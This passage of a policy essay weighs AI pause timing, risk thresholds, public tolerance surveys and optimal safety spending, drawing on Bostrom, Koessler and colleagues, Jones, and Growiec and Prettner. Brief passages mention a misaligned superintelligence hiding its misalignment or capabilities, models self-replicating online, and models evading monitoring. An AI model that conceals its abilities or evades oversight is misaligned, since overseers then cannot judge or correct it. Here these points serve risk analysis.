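A pause that starts too early may stop the development of the stronger models that safety researchers need to study. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, a pause in which safety work removes 1% of the risk a year is worthwhile only if the risk is above 69%, while one in which the risk falls at 70% a year is worthwhile above 2%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should therefore reject an early pause with the slower rate of progress and support a later one with the faster rate. With an extinction hazard of 0.1%, the same person should support both, since even the slower one is worthwhile above 9%.

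Starting early also carries a political risk. A commenter on Gloor's post imagined a big campaign to stop GPT-5 because it might end the world. The campaign fails, nothing terrible happens, the same thing happens with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and by the time a dangerous model appears, nobody takes the idea of a pause seriously. The commenter would wait to campaign until there was a significant chance of imminent danger. But that could be too late, because laws and treaties take years to negotiate.

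**The pause never ends.** Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge might also always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 15%. If a future without superintelligence is worth very little compared with a successful launch, a chance of about 6% that the pause becomes permanent cancels the gain. If that future is worth half as much as a successful launch, the gain is cancelled at a chance of about 14%. A permanent pause is no loss for anyone who thinks the risk will stay too high to justify building superintelligence at all.

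Gloor accepts that the side effects of a pause deserve discussion but insists on comparing the alternatives with the best pause people could realistically get, rather than one designed without regard to them. That is a fair demand, and it applies to supporters of a pause too, because the pause a campaign produces may be worse than the one its organisers had in mind.

### Conditional pauses

A conditional pause starts only when tests show that a system has reached a certain level of danger, and ends when its developers can show they have dealt with that danger. For example, a regulator might make a company stop once its model completes most of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on the internet without help. The main alternative is an unconditional pause, such as an immediate ban on models more powerful than today's best.

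Supporters of the conditional version point out that it gives researchers stronger models to work with. They also expect it to last longer, because clear evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. It is also easier to agree on, because hardly anyone objects to the principle that companies shouldn't build a system that would be very dangerous, and the rule doesn't require them to give up anything they already do. Its drawbacks are that it is harder to explain in a slogan, that companies could game the tests, and that the trigger might come too late. A lower trigger makes a late pause less likely but causes more false alarms.

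People who think the overall risk is too low for an unconditional pause can still support a conditional one. Suppose a test sounds an alarm for 90% of the systems that would cause a catastrophe and 10% of those that wouldn't. Someone who starts at 5% should move to 32% if the alarm sounds and to about 0.6% if it doesn't. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, and the harm from waiting is the ordinary mortality Bostrom counts, this person should launch at 5% but pause at 32%. Someone who starts at 1% would reach only 8% after an alarm and would still want to launch.

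The impersonal view favors waiting until the risk falls to about 1%, so a pass is reassuring only if the test is good. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its misalignment or its abilities. If the test caught only half of the catastrophic systems, someone who started at 5% would still put the risk at 2.8% after a pass and should keep waiting.

Bostrom's last model has a similar structure. The planner doesn't know which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, the initial risk takes, and learns more from repeated tests. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety work stays productive for longer, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk slightly,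 from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner does better in both, by about 3% to 4%, because safe systems launch sooner and dangerous ones later. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision.

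## How much catastrophic risk a society will tolerate

A conditional pause needs a trigger, so someone has to decide how much risk is too much. In aviation, nuclear power and many other industries, regulators decide this in advance by setting a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm they will accept. If a company estimates that an activity would exceed the limit, it adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. The activity doesn't go ahead unless the safeguards bring the risk within the limit.

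A limit on risk can be far below the break-even probability. A chemical plant might do a region much more good than harm and still exceed the limit, because it would expose its neighbours to more risk than the regulator thinks anyone should have to bear.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death from a plant is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives these figures and explains that many industries use two limits, as the UK nuclear industry does. If a risk falls between the two limits, the company must keep it "as low as reasonably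 practicable", which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

A 5% risk of extinction over 75 years is about 0.07% a year, or 1 in 1,460. That is about seven times the UK's upper limit and 700 times the lower one. Since extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it is also about 0.07% a year, so comparing that risk with limits on individual risk makes some sense.

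Under this test, the decision depends on whose estimate is right. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is between the two limits, so a regulator who treated superintelligence like a nuclear plant would allow it with strict safeguards. The AI specialists' 3% works out at nearly four times the upper limit, so the same regulator would forbid it.

The comparison is rough, though. The UK limit applies to a single plant, while the 5% covers every AI system in the world. The result also depends on the unit of time. Spread evenly over the 75 years, a 5% risk is about 1 in 13 million per hour, which is only 80 times the aviation limit. But passengers are in the air for a few hours at a time, while everyone would be exposed to the risk from a superintelligence continuously.

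Nuclear power and superintelligence also differ in their benefits. US nuclear regulators set their limits partly by looking at the risks of coal, the competing way to generate electricity. Superintelligence has no obvious alternative that would bring the same benefits as quickly.

A limit on individual risk also ignores how many people die at once. If an event that kills a million people, roughly the MIT survey's threshold for a catastrophe, has a 10% chance of happening over five years, the average person's risk of dying in it is about 1 in 390,000 a year. That is well below the UK's upper limit. Yet IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks.

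Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people, and these limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Anyone who wants AI to meet "the standard of other industries" therefore has to specify the industry and the country.

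Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. Few have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Shipping regulators tried to, by estimating how much benefit justifies one death in aviation and applying the same ratio to ships. They used airlines' revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that measuring benefit by revenue would work badly for AI, because the value of a scientific breakthrough may never appear in the developer's revenue.

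### Experiments that might kill everyone

Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction that burned up the atmosphere or the oceans (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). The physicist Emil Konopinski and colleagues gave convincing reasons to think it couldn't. They did not estimate a probability, and they recommended more work in case the reaction could spread in some more complicated way.

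In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to proceed with the tests if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and calculations had put it slightly below that. If a catastrophe would have killed everyone, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, counting only the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive. That may have seemed tolerable in the middle of a world war.

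Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at Los Alamos, told him in 2000 that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that three in a million was about the most risk Compton would accept. The case counts against relying on risk limits, because Compton had one and the estimate that fell just below it seems to have been invented.

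#### The collider bounds

Around 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in the US, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also offered evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. And if such particles were destroying stars, astronomers would see more of them explode.

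From this evidence, one group calculated that the probability of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. A second group's bounds ran from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. In an earlier draft, the second group described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that description after criticism from Kent, and in the revised paper they didn't try to say what risk was acceptable.

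A 1 in 50 million risk of death is ordinary for one person, about the same as an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But the collider would have imposed it on six billion people at once, so the bound allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound allowed for 60,000. Kent thinks it clear that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. If people are averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number for certain, so the bound wasn't reassuring enough by itself.

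The physicist who led the safety panel at CERN, the European laboratory planning a similar experiment, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Calling the calculation absurd doesn't identify an error in it. One can reasonably deny that expected deaths are all that matters, but as with Jones's cutoffs, treating extinction as worse than the number of deaths alone suggests would only lower the acceptable probability.

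Kent derives a limit from British policy on nuclear waste. A disposal site has to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it is below 1 in a million a year, and the accidents in question would typically kill about five. Allowing the same number of expected deaths in a population of six billion gives

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{5}{6\times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15} \text{ a year.}$$

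If future generations count equally, and there might be $10^{17}$ future people, the limit falls to about $10^{-22}$ a year.

| Limit | Probability | How far a 5% risk over 75 years exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear plants, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 a year | 7 times |
| UK nuclear plants, broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million a year | 700 times |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million, once | 17,000 times |
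| "Asteroid test" | 1 in a billion a year | 700,000 times |
| Kent, people now alive | $10^{-15}$ a year | 700 billion times |
| Kent, with future generations | $10^{-22}$ a year | $7\times10^{18}$ times |

People at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser standard, the asteroid test, which allows an artificial extinction risk if that risk is smaller than the natural one from asteroids. Kent thinks it is a mistake to excuse an avoidable risk by pointing to one that nobody can avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year wouldn't get much sympathy for saying that far more die of natural causes.

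The strict limits also leave out benefits. Kent calls this objection "partially fair", since even a small chance that a collider discovery would save many lives could outweigh a risk of $10^{-15}$. The objection is much stronger for AI, which might cure ageing or multiply economic growth, benefits that nobody builds a collider to achieve. Jones reaches cutoffs of 2% and above by counting benefits on that scale. A limit of $10^{-15}$ makes sense when people bear a risk on someone else's behalf, but is hard to defend when they might choose the risk for themselves.

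The collider figures were also upper bounds on a risk that was probably zero, whereas P(doom) is a degree of belief about the risk itself. There is no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival to check P(doom) against.

A better estimate of P(doom) would not help someone who accepts a limit as low as $10^{-15}$ a year, because every published estimate exceeds that limit, unless LeCun's "below 0.01%" means a probability more than a billion times smaller than 0.01%. A better estimate could help someone who applies the UK nuclear limits, because the published estimates fall on both sides of them.

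### Should AI have a risk threshold?

A company that releases a model accepts some risk, whether or not it states how much. Koessler and colleagues think companies and regulators should start stating how much they accept.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern what people care about, harm to society. Regulators can also use measures that are easier to check, such as computing power. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. But computing power is a very imperfect guide to danger. A capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers safety measures, is a better guide, but it still leaves out how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

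A common unit would also help companies spend their safety budgets sensibly. If one capability threshold allows a 1% risk of a cyberattack that kills a thousand people, and another allows a 0.01% risk of an equally deadly biological attack, the company could probably save more lives by moving effort from biosecurity to cybersecurity, but it might never notice this without estimates of the risks.

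Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues admit that it gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate, as Compton's case illustrates. They suggest that a company could use outside assessors and give each of them only one step to estimate. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance that AI helps an attacker get hold of a pathogen, and another the chance that it helps the attacker release it. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the total, but it doesn't protect against a shared bias. If each of five estimates is half of what it should be, the total will be 32 times too low.

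Some critics object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its supplier to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already deal with this problem, because being one cause of a harm isn't enough to make someone liable. A regulator could limit the threshold to harm that comes directly from the AI or its users, and could focus on single events that cause large-scale harm. It could then leave out, for instance, harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

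The biggest obstacle to using risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise against letting a risk threshold decide anything by itself. They recommend using it mainly to choose capability thresholds, which companies would then use for day-to-day decisions.

#### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Suppose a regulator won't allow any model to add more than 0.1% a year to the probability of an engineered pandemic. Fifty groups a year would try to cause one, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. A model reaches the limit when it raises each group's chance to 3 in 100,000, because

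$$50 \times \frac{3-1}{100{,}000} = 0.1\%.$$

The capability threshold therefore belongs at the test result that corresponds to tripling a group's chance of success. If safeguards blocked nine out of ten attempts to use the model this way, the model could raise the chance 21-fold before reaching the limit.

The company can then test its models against the capability threshold without arguing about probabilities each time. But the threshold is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. If 500 groups would try instead of 50, the model would reach the limit when it raised each group's chance by a fifth. Koessler and colleagues accept this and say that expert judgment and principles of safe design should also influence the threshold.

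The total risk a limit allows also depends on how much activity it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. AI regulators would have to make a similar choice. Suppose society tolerates a 1% risk of catastrophe in total, and companies launch 30 dangerous systems. A limit of 1% for each system would allow a total risk of 26%. To keep the total at 1%, the limit for each system would have to be about 0.03%.

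Regulators could instead limit the risk that a launch *adds* to existing risk. This works for dangers such as cyberattacks, which would happen without AI too, but it could let companies use their rivals to excuse dangerous launches. Suppose two companies are each about to launch a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and only the first launch would affect the overall risk. Each can say that it adds no risk because its rival would have launched anyway. Both would pass the test, even though the world would still face a 10% risk.

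### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable" without enough safeguards. The companies could define these thresholds by estimated risk, by capabilities or in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks based on capabilities. OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds", but they described what a model could do and gave no probability of harm.

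Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the probability and severity of harm it would accept. The closest was Google's 2018 promise to proceed with risky AI only where the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. A company that estimated a 20% risk of catastrophe could still claim to meet that standard if it judged the benefits to be large enough.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which rates the safety practices of leading AI companies, found that even the strongest lacked credible long-term strategies for managing risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the safety practices emerging at AI companies often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it. In the established process, an organisation decides during planning how much risk is acceptable, before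 it looks for dangers.

The fact that AI companies keep building despite their leaders' high estimates of the risk of catastrophe doesn't show that the leaders find that risk acceptable. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk at about 10–25% and continue to build. They may think that it would be just as high, or higher, if they stopped and their rivals went on. To learn what they would tolerate, one would have to ask what they would do if stopping reliably brought the risk to zero.

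#### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI labs to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability.

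OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the steps by perplexity, or equivalently "pretraining loss", which indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower values mean better predictions. Labs would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and would promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

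Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for a measure of intelligence and thanks OpenAI for publishing its own figures, from which competitors can also learn how far it has got. He quotes someone at the evaluation group METR who isn't sure perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone. Labs keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a limit on computing power would allow increasingly capable models over time.

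Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that pretraining loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn through reward and penalty to write code and solve problems.

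凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks that labs could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays as capable. And if the limit covered only the first stage of training, labs would put more effort into the second, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure how capable the finished model is,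 how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. But even with a better measure of capability, the labs would still have to decide where to set the limits. Suppose two labs agree that a planned model will score 170 on some shared scale. If one thinks the model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks it has a 10% chance, they will probably disagree about whether the limit should allow it, even if both would tolerate a 1% risk. They could also agree about the risk but disagree about how much is tolerable. The required safeguards raise the same difficulty, since someone has to decide how good the monitoring must be.

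Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a little harsh, because the proposal requires labs to demonstrate enough safeguards before going further. The criticism would be fair if each lab judged its own demonstration. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to define acceptable risk, because the public bears it.

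### What the public says it would accept

If the public's view should determine the limit, one could ask people. SARA 2025 (the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence), a survey of 933 people in Australia, found 80% support for a ten-year delay. According to Noetel, a majority supported even a 50-year delay, and 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

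Noetel says that expert forecasts make AI at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. He appears to be comparing expected deaths. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000 a year, which fits his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day. Over 75 years, that would be 45 million deaths, or about 0.55% of the world's population. A 0.55% chance that everyone dies, with no deaths otherwise, has the same expected death toll.

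The 94% probably didn't have such a strict limit in mind. For AI to cause no more than 150 expected deaths a year, the risk of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 55 million a year, or 0.00014% over 75 years. Yet about half of the respondents were apparently willing to accept a 1% risk, about 7,000 times as much, if the benefits were large enough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample gave both answers. Those people can't have meant the aviation standard as a fixed limit on catastrophic risk. More likely, they meant that AI should be very safe, and the question gave them no reason to ask for less.

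The question about a 1% risk is more informative because it pairs the risk with a benefit. In Bostrom's simple model, 20 more years of life would justify a risk of up to one third, or 15% with a discount rate of 3%. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk even when the benefits included a solution to climate change. This result lends some support to Häggström's doubt that the model describes what people want.

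Some of those who refused may have doubted that the benefits would arrive, since only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. But distrust alone isn't enough to explain the refusals, because even a one in four chance of the extra 20 years would justify a risk of about 11% in the undiscounted model. People who refuse a 1% risk may care a great deal about humanity's survival. To justify refusing in that model, they would have to value it as much as about 1,900 years of their own lives. They may also feel that nobody should gamble with everyone's lives, in which case no number of extra years would persuade them.

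The support for a ten-year delay is harder to interpret. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay saves about 370 million lives in expectation. But as with Gloor's five-year pause, the net effect depends on how many ordinary deaths AI would have prevented in the meantime. If it would have prevented more than about 60% of them, more lives would be lost than saved. Respondents might have been less keen on a delay if they had considered that it would also delay treatments by ten years.

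People also find it hard to take the size of small probabilities into account. Someone who supports a delay that reduces the risk from 5% to 0.5% might support it just as readily if the risk fell only to 4%. A survey could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different numbers. If support hardly changed, the 80% figure would show that Australians want caution, but it would be weak evidence of how much risk they would tolerate.

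Respondents also may not believe the risks that a survey asks them to imagine. In an October 2025 poll by Roy Morgan, only 25% of 1,413 Australians said that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. Many of the people who want AI to be as safe as flying may therefore think it already meets that standard for extinction risk. They could support a very strict limit and still oppose a pause, because they don't expect AI to exceed it.

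In a small poll on an online forum, the median limit on acceptable risk was 1%. This is close to the Australian result, where a 1% risk split respondents in half, but the agreement may not mean much, because people who answer forum polls about AI are an unusual group and 1% is the first number that comes to mind for a small risk. Anyone using 1% as a legal limit would first need to check that people still chose it when a survey also offered 0.1% and 0.01%.

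Still, the surveys are better evidence of what the public would tolerate than anything the companies have published. They suggest that a government that knowingly accepted a 5% or 10% risk would be acting against many citizens' wishes, at least if the benefits were no larger than those in the Australian question. If the limit were 1% by 2100, the decision would depend on whose forecast the government believed. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, which is over the limit. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is under it.

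## How the level of risk sets the amount worth spending on safety

A government that can't stop other countries or companies from building dangerous AI can still pay to make it safer. The most it should pay is

$$P \times r \times N \times L.$$

As before, $P$ is the risk level and $r$ is the proportional reduction. $N$ is the number of people the government wants to protect, and $L$ is the value of a statistical life.

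As in Jones's growth model, $L$ comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, for example by buying bike helmets or smoke alarms. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as \$11.8 million, with a range from about \$7 million to \$16.5 million.

The United States has 340 million people, so if AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 3.4 million American lives. At a round \$10 million per life, that is \$34 trillion, more than the country's GDP of about \$31 trillion a year.

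| Risk level | Value of removing all of it | Worth paying each year for ten years to remove a tenth of it | Share of the risk that 1% of GDP a year for ten years must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | \$3.4 trillion | \$34 billion (0.1% of GDP) | 91% |
| 1% | \$34 trillion | \$340 billion (1.1% of GDP) | 9% |
| 10% | \$340 trillion | \$3.4 trillion (11% of GDP) | 0.9% |

Spending 1% of GDP on safety is hard to justify if the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, because it would have to remove nearly all of that risk to be worthwhile. If the risk is 10%, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough.

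The \$340 trillion shouldn't be taken literally. It comes to \$1 million per person, which most people don't have, and the \$10 million comes from choices about much smaller risks. The yearly payment in the same row, \$10,000 per person, is at least possible.

### Jones's model of safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. He first compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones doesn't base his conclusion on this comparison, because nobody showed that 4% was the right amount.

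In his model, people live through one dangerous period, normally ten years. They divide their income between consumption and safety, and at the end of the period AI either kills everyone or does not. If people spend $x$ on safety, the risk is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha x}.$$

$\delta_0$ is the risk with no safety spending, $\varphi$ is the share of that risk that money could remove, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly money removes that share. At the best budget, another dollar would do as much good spent on consumption as on safety.

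Jones assumes that the baseline risk is 1% and that money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. An average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption today, or about 120 after ten years of ageing and discounting. The coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2.

With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best budget is 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. For a starting risk of 10%, the same formula gives about 40%. The budget grows more slowly than the risk because the cheapest reductions in risk come first and each further cut in consumption does more harm to people's welfare.

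The other inputs matter about as much. The best budget falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part, and to 8.3% if a life is valued at \$5 million. It rises to 29.5% if the planner also counts one future generation as large as the present population. Very effective spending also lowers the best budget, to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove the risk that can be removed.

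Jones's average of slightly over 8% of GDP comes from ten million simulations with random inputs, including a risk between zero and 2%. The best budget was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13%.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With the model's other inputs at their baseline values, this happens when the risk for the decade is below about 0.24%. Published estimates fall on both sides of this break-even probability. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade, so the best budget is zero. The AI specialists' 3% is about 0.4% a decade, which makes the best budget 6% of GDP.

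#### Ten years of costs

These budgets look far too large even under Jones's assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cost about \$86,000 per person and, in the baseline case, lower each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At \$10 million per life, that reduction is worth \$25,000 per person. The first dollars spent reduce risk more than the average dollar does, but each still buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

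Jones values eliminating the removable half of the risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and it removes only two thirds of that half. The model seems to count only one year of lost consumption, although people give it up for ten. Jones's slides from August 2025 use the same numbers.

Counting the cost for all ten years raises the break-even risk about tenfold, to 2.4%. The budgets of 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2% would then be best at risks of roughly 5%, 10% and 20%. In most of the simulations with a risk of at most 2%, the best budget would be zero.

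This makes the case for spending 1% of GDP depend much more on the level of risk, but doesn't refute it. On Jones's baseline assumptions, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would remove about 3% of the risk. If the risk is 1%, the spending has to remove 9% of it to be worthwhile, so 3% is too little. If the risk is 5%, the spending has to remove only 1.8% of it, so the same programme is easily worthwhile.

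### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley ask for much less money. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the total risk at 17% for the century, or about 1.85% for the next decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

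Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the US government that would cost less than \$400 billion over the decade and, they estimate, cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, that reduction saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth \$1.27 trillion at \$7 million each. Discounting this at 7% a year for ten years leaves \$646 billion, well above the cost. They chose most of these inputs to be unfavourable to their case. If the measures cut the risk by 0.5 points, which they consider more likely, and lives and discounting are given more usual values, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

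The level of risk hardly affects this calculation, because the assumed reduction is a fixed number of percentage points. The risk only has to be high enough for the package to reduce it by 0.1 percentage points.

Most of the package is for other dangers, though. At most \$10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to biosecurity. Under the same conservative values, \$10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate of the AI risk is 10% for the century, or about 1% for the decade, so the spending would have to remove one part in 700 of the decade's risk. That is a much easier test than a budget of 1% of GDP has to meet.

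#### Why not count future generations?

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue for spending on safety because extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify policies too extreme for a democracy. If the loss of those lives would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people now for even a tiny reduction in the risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and voters would soon remove it from office.

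They also think longtermists would gain little from it. The best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Halving either chance cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but then halving the other removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

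For things that mainly help future people, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, the government should spend what citizens are willing to give. If each citizen were willing to give \$5 a year, that would be \$1.65 billion a year.

Their political point is convincing. The claim that a longtermist policy would reduce the risk only slightly more is less convincing for AI. The most effective measure might be a long delay that fails the cost-benefit test because people now alive would lose the benefits of AI. On the impersonal view, such a delay could be worth far more than everything in the package.

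### Paying for certain safety

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much higher figures than Jones because they ask a different question. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they assume that nobody can halt AI and compare two futures. In one, AI takes over the economy and growth accelerates, but AI may kill everyone. In the other, growth is just as fast and AI is certain to be safe, but people permanently give up a fixed share of their consumption. The willingness to pay is the share that makes the two futures equally good.

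Their best-known result is that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption to avoid even a small risk. In the small-risk case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone immediately after taking over, and a 1% chance that an AI which starts out safe kills everyone 50 years later. The planner would give up between 12% and 98% of consumption to avoid this, depending on growth and the discount rate. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the figure is 25%.

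The payments are so high because Growiec and Prettner use logarithmic utility and set a very high value on being alive. Giving up 10% of consumption lowers utility by 0.105 units a year, however rich people are. Their figures imply that an average future year of life is worth at least 11.8 units, so an immediate 1% risk lowers expected utility by the equivalent of at least 0.118 units a year, slightly more than the 10% cut does. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, an average year is worth about 21 units, so the planner would give up 2% of consumption to remove an immediate risk of 0.1%, 19% to remove a risk of 1%, and 87.5% to remove a risk of 10%.

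For an overall risk of 0.01%, the planner would pay around 0.2%. Growiec and Prettner say that the planner would pay at least 10% even on Yann LeCun's estimate of below 0.01%, but the 10% is for a world where AI has already taken over, and they give that only a 0.5% chance when illustrating LeCun's view.

### Does the money buy safety?

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world's underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But their planner pays to remove all of the risk, and they don't model how much of it actual spending would remove. Their figures are therefore upper limits on a safety budget, and a project that removes a thousandth of the risk is worth only a tiny fraction of them.

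Jones models how spending reduces risk, but he has no data on how effective it is, so he tries nearly every value from useless to excellent. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match the evidence about this one, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They admit that they don't have room to defend this claim fully. The figure is a plausible and fairly modest guess.

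A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) complained that the summary of the argument left out how much risk reduction each dollar buys. The commenter added that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse each other of increasing it. Even a moderate chance of doing harm greatly reduces the amount worth spending. If a programme has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth, it reduces the risk by 2% in expectation, so it is worth a fifth as much as a programme that certainly removes a tenth.

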